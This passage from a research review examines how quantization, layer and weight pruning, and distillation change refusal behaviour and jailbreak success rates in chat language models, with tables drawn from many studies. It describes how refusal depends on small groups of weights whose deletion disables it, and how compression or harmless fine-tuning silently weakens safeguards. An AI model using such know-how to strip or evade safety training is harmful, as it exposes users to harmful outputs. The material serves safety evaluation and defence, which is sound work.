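| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 62.8 | 18.1 | 35.3 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 8.8 |

Refusal rates usually hold up until the number of bits drops below a threshold, and then fall steeply. The threshold varies by model. At 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B had lost more than a third of its refusal rate, while Gemma-2-9B had lost almost none. Within the Qwen family, larger models kept more of their refusal rate down to 3 bits, but not at 2.

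Llama-3.1-8B's higher refusal rate at 3 bits does not mean it became safer. On a separate test, it refused 30.4 percent of safe prompts, up from 7.6 percent. It also answered 12 percent of the HarmBench requests it had originally refused.

Xu and colleagues describe the loss of safety as silent because quality measures can miss it. Their main example is Mistral-7B at 4 bits. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, it answered 15.2 percent of those it had originally refused, while its perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy, where lower is better) rose only 3 percent. But its overall refusal rate on AdvBench barely moved, from 63.1 to 61.9 percent, because it also refused almost as many requests that it had originally answered. That suggests its refusals became less stable rather than generally weaker. The collapse of Qwen2.5-7B was easy to detect, since its perplexity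 rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a more convincing example of silent loss. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 91.9 to 74.6 percent while its perplexity rose from 5.3 to 6.7, an increase that an engineer might accept.

The differences between models depend partly on how the cache shares its scale factors. Each key or value vector has many entries, called channels, and the channel with the widest range determines the step for all channels that share its scale. The average squared rounding error is about $s^2/12$. If the shared range is $R$ and a channel's own range is $R_c$, giving that channel its own scale reduces its squared error by the fraction

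$$1-\left(\frac{R_c}{R}\right)^2$$

The reduction is 98 percent for a channel with an eighth of the shared range and zero for the widest channel. Separate scales should therefore preserve refusal in models where it depends on narrow channels, but help little where it depends on the widest ones.

Gemma-2-9B seems to be a model of the first kind. At 2 bits, it answered 91.8 percent of the AdvBench requests it had originally refused, but only 2.7 percent when each group of 64 channels had its own scale. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's figure at 4 bits only from 90.3 to 88.2 percent. Keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits lowered Qwen's figure to 1.9 percent and used 7 percent more memory than a fully 4-bit cache.

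Even at 8 bits, the choice of number format can affect how often a model still refuses. With an evenly spaced 8-bit grid, Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.2 percent of the requests it had originally refused. In vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models, it answered 7.1 percent with one 8-bit floating-point format and 30.3 percent with another.

### Training during quantization, and repair

Some quantization methods also train the model, either to adapt it to the lower precision or to improve it afterwards. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three such methods with AWQ, which only rounds the weights. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose rate before quantization was 0.3 percent. The training data was ordinary conversations.

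| Method | Trains the model? | 8 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) | 3 bits (%) | 2 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | No | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| AQLM | Yes | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| LLM-QAT | Yes | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| QLoRA | Yes | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |

For the methods that involve training, most of the loss was already present at 8 bits, where rounding errors are tiny, and going from 8 to 4 bits added less than 2 points. This suggests that training caused most of the loss at these levels. Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning the same model on harmless instructions, without quantization, caused about as large a loss as AQLM or LLM-QAT did at 8 bits. Chen and colleagues did not give a full-precision copy the same training, so their results cannot separate the effect of training from that of rounding. Below 4 bits, rounding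 probably contributed much more.

AWQ's rate of 10.5 percent at 8 bits is harder to explain, because 8-bit weights did little harm in other studies. Chen and colleagues also report 42.4 percent for AWQ at 4 bits, but in a test that changed how the model chose its words. The unquantized model already scored 25.1 percent in that test, so quantization added about 17 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues repaired a quantized model by training it to prefer the original model's answers to its own on the same prompts. They changed only the weights that seemed most important for safety. They scored each weight $w$ by $|w\cdot\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w|$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on sample answers. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Updating the top 60 percent of weights reduced the attack success rate of a 4-bit model from 42.2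 to 1.8 percent in 1.2 hours on one processor. Updating only the top 20 percent left it at 13.9 percent. The prompts in this test came from ordinary conversations, so training a slightly altered copy to imitate its original may restore refusal even without harmful requests. This may not work for a linearized model, which differs far more from its original.

Al Hakim and colleagues avoided training by keeping the weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. Their main version kept 60 percent of the weights at 16 bits, which averages 11.2 bits per weight and loses most of the memory saving. Keeping 20 percent lowers the average to 6.4 bits. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B quantized this way gave harmful answers to 6.7 percent of requests, compared with 9.7 percent for the original model and 9.0 percent for the ordinary AWQ copy.

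The main version also raised the share of safe replies to harmful Korean requests from 15.2 percent in the original Llama-3.1-8B to 66.1 percent, so it must have done more than restore the original's behaviour. Rounding may have made the model refuse more often in general, as it did with Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B. Testing the model on harmless Korean requests would be a good way to check.

### Why the studies disagree

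Bit width accounts for part of the disagreement. Rounding weights to 8 bits usually changes refusal rates by no more than a few points. At 2 bits, large safety losses are common for both weights and caches. Most of the disagreement concerns 3 and 4 bits, where the outcome depends on the combination of method and model.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, show how closely the two interact. They put 1,067 difficult safety questions to two models and measured the share of safe answers:

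| Version | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QUIP# at 4 bits, so using fewer bits does not always make a model less safe.

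The same method can also produce very different results in different studies. In Kadadekar's study, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost most of its refusals after AWQ quantization. In Al Hakim and colleagues' English tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, AWQ changed the rates of harmful answers by less than 3 percentage points. Small models may be more fragile, and the software and calibration data may also have differed. The largest losses in Kadadekar's study were in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, so those figures are a poor guide to larger models.

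The effect of quantization on safety can also vary by language. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, the share of safe replies fell from 83.3 to 78.7 percent in English and from 31.9 to 15.3 percent in Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed the larger drop. Safety training may be less robust to quantization in languages that it covers less well.

Some of the reported harm comes from misclassified replies. One 8-bit method, SmoothQuant, damaged Gemma-7B so badly that it produced only invalid or irrelevant text, but two automatic classifiers labelled every reply to a harmful request as a successful attack. Al Hakim and colleagues therefore excluded the model from their later analysis. Kharinaev and colleagues had five language experts label answers, with a separate category for errors. When Llama-3.1-8B was quantized to 2 bits with QUIP#, the share of safe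 answers fell by 11.8 percentage points. Unsafe answers accounted for 6.1 of those points and gibberish or repetition for 5.6. A judge with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would have had to count the broken text as one or the other.

Rounding weights to 4 bits without further training most often causes a change of a few points in either direction, but some combinations lose far more. No measure in these studies reliably predicts which ones. Kaya therefore recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit copy with its original.

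### Broken files in public registries

Publishers may not even check that a quantized model works. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. None of the registries it examined documented a functional test. Seven of the files solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. All seven used about 2 or 3 bits per weight and came from models with at most 4 billion parameters. They still produced text at normal speed, and some of it looked fluent.

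Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, and the contents matched the registry's copies exactly, so none of the five was corrupted. The registry had quantized them without calibration data. With calibration, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 at three of the four quantization levels where it had failed. The 1.5-billion-parameter version still worked when quantized without calibration, so a lack of calibration alone does not predict failure.

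A file can also lack the template that puts a conversation into the format the model learned. Two community copies of a DeepSeek coding model had this fault, and their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101 once Patodiya supplied the right format. Safety training uses the same kind of format, so a missing template might also weaken refusal, but Patodiya tested only programming.

Quality checks can catch a broken model. The five rebuilt files had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of their full-precision originals, and Patodiya's 15-task programming test takes about 30 seconds per file. However, these checks would miss a model that works but refuses less. Rebuilding a file shows only that it matches its source and recipe, which offers no protection if someone has prepared the source model so that quantizing it triggers bad behaviour.

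## Pruning

Pruning can do far more damage than quantization. A model that has lost whole layers normally needs healing (further training to repair the damage) before it is usable, so its refusal rate depends on the healing data as well as on the layer removal.

### Weights, neurons and layers

The smallest part an engineer can delete is a single weight, by setting it to zero. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a popular alternative, also considers how large each weight's input usually is:

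$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\|X_j\|$ is the overall size of that input across sample text. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 with an input of size 3 scores 0.3. Wanda would therefore delete the 0.5 weight, whereas magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight.

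Scattered zeros save memory and time only if the software and hardware can skip them. Deleting a whole neuron or attention head makes the weight matrices smaller. Deleting a whole layer, known as depth pruning, is even simpler, and it also removes that layer's computation and its part of the key-value cache. In a mixture of experts, engineers can save time without deleting anything by running fewer experts for each token, but *SafeStart* (2026) reports that this too makes the model less safe.

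### Finding layers to delete

A transformer layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives. If an engineer deletes the layer, the hidden state passes on unchanged, which does little harm if the layer was adding little. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned this idea into a score called Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i^\top x_{i+1}}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_{i+1}\|}\right]$$

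The hidden state $x_i$ enters layer $i$ and $x_{i+1}$ leaves it. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer that turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.1) scores 0.005, and one that turns it into (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.2. Engineers delete the layers with the lowest scores.

Llama-2-13B lost about a quarter of its layers and kept 92 percent of its average score on 13 standard tests. Most of those tests involve choosing between given answers, so they can miss damage to a model's ability to write. After a similar cut, Llama-2-7B's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Men and colleagues pruned base models, which had no safety training to test.

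Block Influence may also undervalue layers that matter for refusal. Because it averages over all tokens, a layer can score low even if it has a large effect at the few positions that determine whether the model refuses. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Refusal transferred mainly with the feed-forward weights, and the middle layers contributed most. Men and colleagues found the most expendable layers in the middle and later parts of their models, so these could include layers that matter for refusal.

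### Four models with missing layers

Dhoka and colleagues used Block Influence to prune four small chat models in October 2026, removing between 12.5 and 25 percent of their layers. They chose cuts that left enough ability to measure, because an earlier attempt to remove four of Llama's 16 layers had reduced five of its six abilities to the level of guessing. The table gives the percentage of each original score that remained before healing:

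| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Structured output | 6 | 4 | 21 | 49 |
| Following instructions | 43 | 20 | 33 | 66 |
| Knowledge | 76 | 57 | 87 | 72 |
| Safety | 75 | 80 | 77 | 85 |
| Safety, corrected for guessing | 39 | 37 | 29 | 64 |

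Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request to a software tool. It nearly vanished in every model, as did mathematics. Safety seems to have survived well, but only because of how the score works. If $R_u$ is the share of unsafe prompts that a model refuses and $R_b$ is the share of benign prompts that it refuses, the score is

$$B=\frac{R_u+(1-R_b)}{2}$$

A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 50 percent. Three of the models lost more than 60 percent of their safety score above that floor. Their refusal rates on unsafe prompts, a more direct measure of the damage, fell from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent.

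Some of the replies that replaced refusals after pruning may have been useless text rather than harmful help. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases, and they did not judge whether the other replies were harmful. After pruning, only 10 percent of Llama's attempts at structured output were in a readable format.

### Healing with and without safety examples

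For healing, the researchers prepared six sets of training examples, with answers generated by the unpruned model. One set covered safety and mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. In the simplest healing runs, each set supplied an equal share of one million tokens. Other runs used more data for the abilities that had declined most, or used a planner that chose the mixture after 21 short trial runs. The planner's mixture for Qwen had no safety examples.

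The table shows the results for Qwen, averaged over three runs for each healed version. Figures marked "about" follow from the published safety scores.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Benign prompts refused (%) | Difference (points) | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 51 | 46 | 73 |
| Pruned, not healed | 29–51 (range for all four models) | not reported | about 17 | about 58 |
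| Healed, equal shares | about 99 | 59 | about 40 | about 70 |
| Healed, equal shares, 4.48 million tokens | about 98 | 52 | about 46 | about 73 |
| Healed, more data for what broke most | about 68 | 9 | about 59 | about 80 |
| Healed, no safety examples | 50 | 6 | 44 | about 72 |

The original Qwen was overcautious and refused half of the benign prompts. Healing with equal shares of data restored the original behavior, including the excess caution. Healing without safety examples produced a model that rarely refused benign prompts but also answered half of the unsafe ones.

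The comparison helps to separate the damage done by pruning from the effect of leaving safety examples out of the retraining. Pruning cut the difference between Qwen's refusal rates on unsafe and benign prompts from 46 points to about 17. Both healing mixtures restored most of that difference, even the one without safety examples. But the two healed models refused at very different rates, although they started from the same pruned weights and trained on the same number of tokens. The pruned network was clearly still able to refuse nearly all the unsafe prompts, so when it refused only half of them after healing, this was mainly because the retraining lacked safety data rather than because layers had been removed.

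The safety score barely changed, from 73 percent for the original model to 72 percent for the one that refused half as many unsafe prompts. That may be why the planner, which optimised for such scores, left out the safety data. A company that automates healing in the same way could make the same mistake without noticing.

SmolLM2 behaved similarly. It refused 75 percent of unsafe prompts and 21 percent of benign ones after healing with equal shares, compared with 43 and 8 percent after healing with one of the planner's mixtures.

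Dhoka and colleagues did not give the unpruned Qwen the same healing without safety examples as a control, so it is unclear whether an intact model would have lost as many refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, though training on the original model's own answers, as here, might reduce the effect. Dhoka and colleagues also give only a range for refusal rates straight after pruning, so it is unclear whether healing without safety data raised or lowered Qwen's refusal of unsafe prompts.

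All four models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the tests used only English. With 100 prompts of each kind, a measured rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. Qwen's fall from 97 to 50 percent is well outside that margin, but smaller differences could be due to chance. The phrase list matched a human reader's judgment on 92 percent of 240 sampled replies and slightly undercounted refusals. The healing data resembled the tests, so a healed model might refuse less reliably on unfamiliar requests.

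### Deleting single weights

Removing scattered weights disrupts a model less than removing layers, and some researchers test the result without healing. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, applied magnitude pruning to six chat models and sent each 100 harmful prompts. The table shows how many replies changed at 10 and 20 percent sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). The study reports total changes and lost refusals, and gained refusals are the first minus the second.

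| Model | Refusals lost, 10% | Refusals gained, 10% | Refusals lost, 20% | Refusals gained, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Pruning did not make models consistently more compliant in Li and colleagues' tests, so the results don't support their conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails" in the case of pruning. Across the six models at 20 percent sparsity, 44 refusals turned into answers and 40 answers turned into refusals. No model's overall refusal rate moved by more than 5 points. At 10 percent sparsity, the models gained more refusals than they lost. Pruning did make individual refusals less stable, which matters to a developer who has tested particular requests.

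Even the gains are uncertain, because the detector counted any reply containing words such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal and so would have missed a harmful answer that came with a warning. The results only partly support the study's suggestion that larger models lose fewer refusals when pruned. The two Llama models fit that pattern, but Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, lost fewer than Mistral, with 7 billion.

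At higher sparsity, the choice of which weights to delete has a clear effect. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, deleted half the weights of two Llama chat models. They ran Wanda with two kinds of sample text: ordinary instructions, and harmful requests that a model had refused. Then they measured attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, with and without added text designed to defeat refusal. They also found the direction in each model's hidden states that controls refusal and compared it with the original's using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change.

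| Model and pruning method | Similarity of refusal direction | Attack success, plain requests (%) | Attack success, with added text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Magnitude | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| Wanda, refused requests | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |
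| Wanda, refused requests | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |

Llama-2's attack success rate on plain requests ranged from 17 to 60 percent across its pruned versions, although every version had lost the same share of its weights. Both models kept more resistance to the added text when refused requests were used as the sample text. This adds no step to the pruning, because Wanda needs sample text anyway.

In all the pruned models, a single direction still controlled refusal. Chhabra and Khalili argue that pruning weakens safety by shifting this direction, whereas quantization leaves it almost unchanged, with similarities of 0.99 or more. Their own results cast doubt on this explanation. In both Llama models, pruning with refused requests moved the direction further than pruning with ordinary instructions, yet the models resisted attacks better. In Llama-2, magnitude pruning and Wanda with refused requests shifted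 the direction by almost the same amount, but the attack success rate on plain requests was 60 percent after magnitude pruning and 17 percent after Wanda. The similarity figures are also hard to compare because in most pruned models the best direction came from a different token position or layer than in the original.

Strengthening the original direction does seem to partly repair the model. When the researchers did this in one layer of the magnitude-pruned Llama-2, its attack success rate on plain requests fell by a fifth, to about 48 percent, which is still three times the rate before pruning.

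### Pruning that raises refusal

Research on which weights support refusal goes back to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which found that safety in two Llama-2 chat models depended on about 3 percent of the weights. Those weights contributed little to other abilities, and deleting them largely disabled refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter model, deleting 10 percent of the weights at random damaged both ability and safety, while deleting the weights least relevant to safety slightly improved the model's resistance to some attacks. Safety that depends on so few weights is fragile. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a defence that gradually removes the most critical weights and retrains the model so that refusal depends less on any small group of them.

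Engineers who prune for efficiency can protect the weights that matter for safety. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds a check to a method that chooses which parts of a layer to skip for each batch of requests. When a request resembles a harmful prompt, the check keeps the parts that are most active on such prompts. At 30 percent pruning, Llama-2-7B refused 57 percent of a set of disguised harmful requests with the check, 38 percent without it, and 32 percent when the skipped parts were chosen at random.

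Pruning can even make a model refuse more than the original did. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for weights that contributed more to a model's unsafe replies than to its safe ones. They deleted these in small steps and reassessed the model after each step, until about 3 percent of the weights were gone. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7 to 93.2 percent. For comparison, they also deleted 3 percent in a single pass, spread evenly across the model:

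| Version of Mistral-7B | Harmful requests with unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Chat quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| 3% deleted in one pass | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| 3% deleted in steps | 1.2 | 46.0 | 7.13 |

The safer model refused twice as many harmless requests, so part of the gain came from refusing more often in general. The trade-off was better in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, where unsafe answers fell from 24.2 to 4.3 percent and refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.7 to 25.3 percent. After pruning, Mistral-7B processed harmful requests much as before, but it was less likely to begin an unsafe answer and more likely to begin a refusal. That fits the idea that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the response. This pruning was done for safety, since deleting 3 percent of the weights saves almost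 no memory, and the results do not show that a model pruned for size would become safer.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest change with a large effect. The researchers deleted between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the weights in three chat models, choosing weights that supported harmful answers but not ordinary tasks. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers used strong methods of getting around refusal. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect. The pruned models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and training them on harmful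 examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the deletion had not removed the underlying knowledge.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the deleted share is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Li and colleagues pruned the same model to 20 percent sparsity, which removed more than 10,000 times as many weights, and its refusal rate rose by only 3 points. The effect on refusals therefore depends on which weights an engineer removes as well as how many, and users can tell little about how often a pruned model will refuse from its sparsity or layer count.

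## Distillation into another model

A quantized or pruned model keeps most of the weights from its developer's safety training. A distilled student may contain none of them, so it refuses harmful requests only if it already did so before distillation or if its new training teaches it to. Engineers mostly use distillation to give a small model some of a large one's abilities, and they choose the training data for that purpose.

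### What reaches the student

Distillation can weaken refusals in a student that starts as a chat model, but a base model has none to lose. As in healing, the student can learn to refuse from the teacher only if the prompts include harmful requests. The developer must also keep the teacher's refusals in the training data, even though they look like failures to someone collecting useful answers.

The student can learn either from the text the teacher writes or from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. With text, the loss for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Averaged over all the answers the teacher might write, this becomes

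$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(p_T)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p_T)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. With unlimited samples, training on the teacher's text would therefore teach the student the same thing as training on its probabilities. In practice, the student often sees only one answer per prompt. If the teacher refuses a certain request nine times in ten, that one answer might be the harmful one, and the student would learn to imitate it. With the probabilities, the student would see both possibilities and their proportions.

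### Harmless data and the chat template

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured what happens when the student already refuses and the data is harmless. They distilled three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into chat models of 2 to 3 billion from the same families. The prompts came from Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions that weakened refusal in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The loss gave equal weight to Dolly's own answers and to the teacher's probabilities:

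$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

They trained each student in two ways. One version saw the instructions inside its chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The other saw the same instructions as plain text. The researchers then tested every version with the template, as most applications would use it. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

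| Student | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 3.0 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 12.2 |
| Distilled without template | 3.1 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| Distilled with template | 5.0 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| Distilled without template | 0.0 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Distilled with template | 4.0 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 19.6 |
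| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
| Distilled without template | 1.1 | 3.3 | 34.9 | 17.8 |
| Distilled with template | 5.9 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 30.8 |

Distillation with the template raised all twelve rates. In the worst cases, Llama on HarmBench and Gemma on SORRY-Bench, the rate more than tripled.

Much of the safety loss after distillation is the familiar effect of training on harmless instructions. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the students on Dolly's answers alone, with the template and no teacher. Four of the six resulting rates on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench were within about 2 points of those after distillation. The other two, both on HarmBench, were higher after distillation, by 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma.

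The reason the template matters is less certain. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model learns to associate refusal with the markers between turns, and that training on thousands of helpful answers after those markers weakens the association. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning blurs the signs of harm in a model's hidden states mainly after those markers. Training on plain text doesn't use the markers.

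The students' hidden states give some support to this idea. Training with the template shifted the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, leaving it with a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 to the original. Without the template, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or higher. But the Llama student trained without the template kept its direction and still answered far more HarmBench requests. The harmless prompts in this measurement also came from Dolly, so some of the shift may reflect what the students learned about that dataset.

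The researchers also tested giving the template to only the teacher or only the student. Attack success on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench stayed within 2.3 points of the original for both Llama and Gemma. The researchers conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but using the template in both models seems the more likely cause, since large losses with the template appeared only in that case. A student whose format differs from its teacher's may also learn less of the teacher's behavior, good or bad.

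Training without the template is at best a partial remedy. It raised the students' instruction-following scores, which measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, from 20–22 to 24–25, compared with 29–30 for training with the template. It also protects mainly those who use the template afterwards. When the researchers tested without it, the Gemma student trained on plain text answered 41.0 percent of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9 percent for the original. People who download a model choose their own format, and the copies that Patodiya found without a template show that they can use the wrong one by accident.

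### When the data consists of refusals

One possible solution is to add harmful requests to the prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's closed model o1-mini and trained three open-weight chat models on its replies. Because o1-mini's probabilities are not available, the students learned from text alone.

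The researchers then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some of them in languages absent from the training. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent. The table shows the figures for the students:

| Student | Original (%) | Trained on all replies (%) | Trained on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

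All three students became less safe, although repeated runs showed that Llama's small increase could be due to chance. Gemma's average over the repeated runs was 19.7 percent, so its loss of safety was real. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

The most likely explanation is the mix of replies that o1-mini wrote. A judge model classed only 57 percent of them as simple refusals. Another 33 percent were "boundary" replies, which engage with a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. These include careful accounts of controversial history, responses to risky role-play, and answers to multiple-choice questions about which behaviour is safe. A student model that copies such replies may learn to engage with dangerous prompts without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen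 became safer than they had been originally, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as it had with the full set of replies.

A model trained only on refusals may refuse more harmless requests as well, and a test made up of unsafe prompts can't detect that. The filtered dataset was also smaller, and the researchers did not compare it with a random selection of the same size.

They offer two further explanations, which are that distillation amplifies the teacher's occasional failures and that the students forget earlier training. They call forgetting the most important factor, but the filtered runs suggest otherwise. The students' scores on school mathematics fell by 4 to 9 points whichever replies they learned from, while their safety depended heavily on which replies were used.

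Part of the increase in unsafe answers also came from better language skills. Qwen originally gave unusable replies to 87 percent of the Swahili prompts, which kept it from giving unsafe answers to them. After training, it gave fewer unusable replies, and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

*To Distill or Not to Distill*, a 2025 manuscript cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that students that learned from probabilities lost about 50 percent more safety than those that learned from text. Probabilities carry more information about the teacher, but this helps preserve safety only if the information concerns refusal.

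### Two recipes for the same base models

Some of the best-known distilled models come from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's worked solutions. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these smaller models with distilled models from the Cogito series built on the same base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

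On a group of tests that mainly measure safe responses to harmful prompts, scored from 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.6 and its R1 version scored 73.4. The R1 version was also less resistant to disguised harmful requests, scoring 43.9 compared with 55.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The R1 version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 83.0 for safe responses, while every Cogito model scored at least 89. A buyer therefore can't infer much about how often a model refuses from the label "distilled" alone.

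Describing the R1 result as a loss is slightly misleading because DeepSeek started both students from base models, which had never had the chat versions' safety training. Adding refusal takes little training, as Sun and colleagues showed when they fine-tuned three R1 students on 1,000 safe answers.

Deniz and colleagues give most attention to a more dramatic drop in "adversarial robustness", where the R1 version of Llama scored 2.6, compared with 56.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. That test measures whether a model still judges sentiment or meaning correctly when someone alters the wording. It does not measure refusal. The score is also suspiciously low, because the questions have two or three possible answers and guessing would do far better. The student model probably failed to give usable answers, perhaps because its long reasoning ran into the 2,048-token limit.

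Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing stage of training in which the student writes text and the teacher corrects it. DeepSeek trained its students only on text that R1 had written, and they argue that this pushes a student towards overconfidence, because the loss is lowest when the student gives the written answer a probability of 1. That is true for a single answer, but averaged over many, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, so the argument works only if the student memorises a few examples too closely. The R1 students' hidden states differed much more from the original models' (average cosine similarities of 0.09 and 0.07) than the Cogito students' did (0.83 and 0.53). But the two recipes also used different teachers and data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the missing stage.

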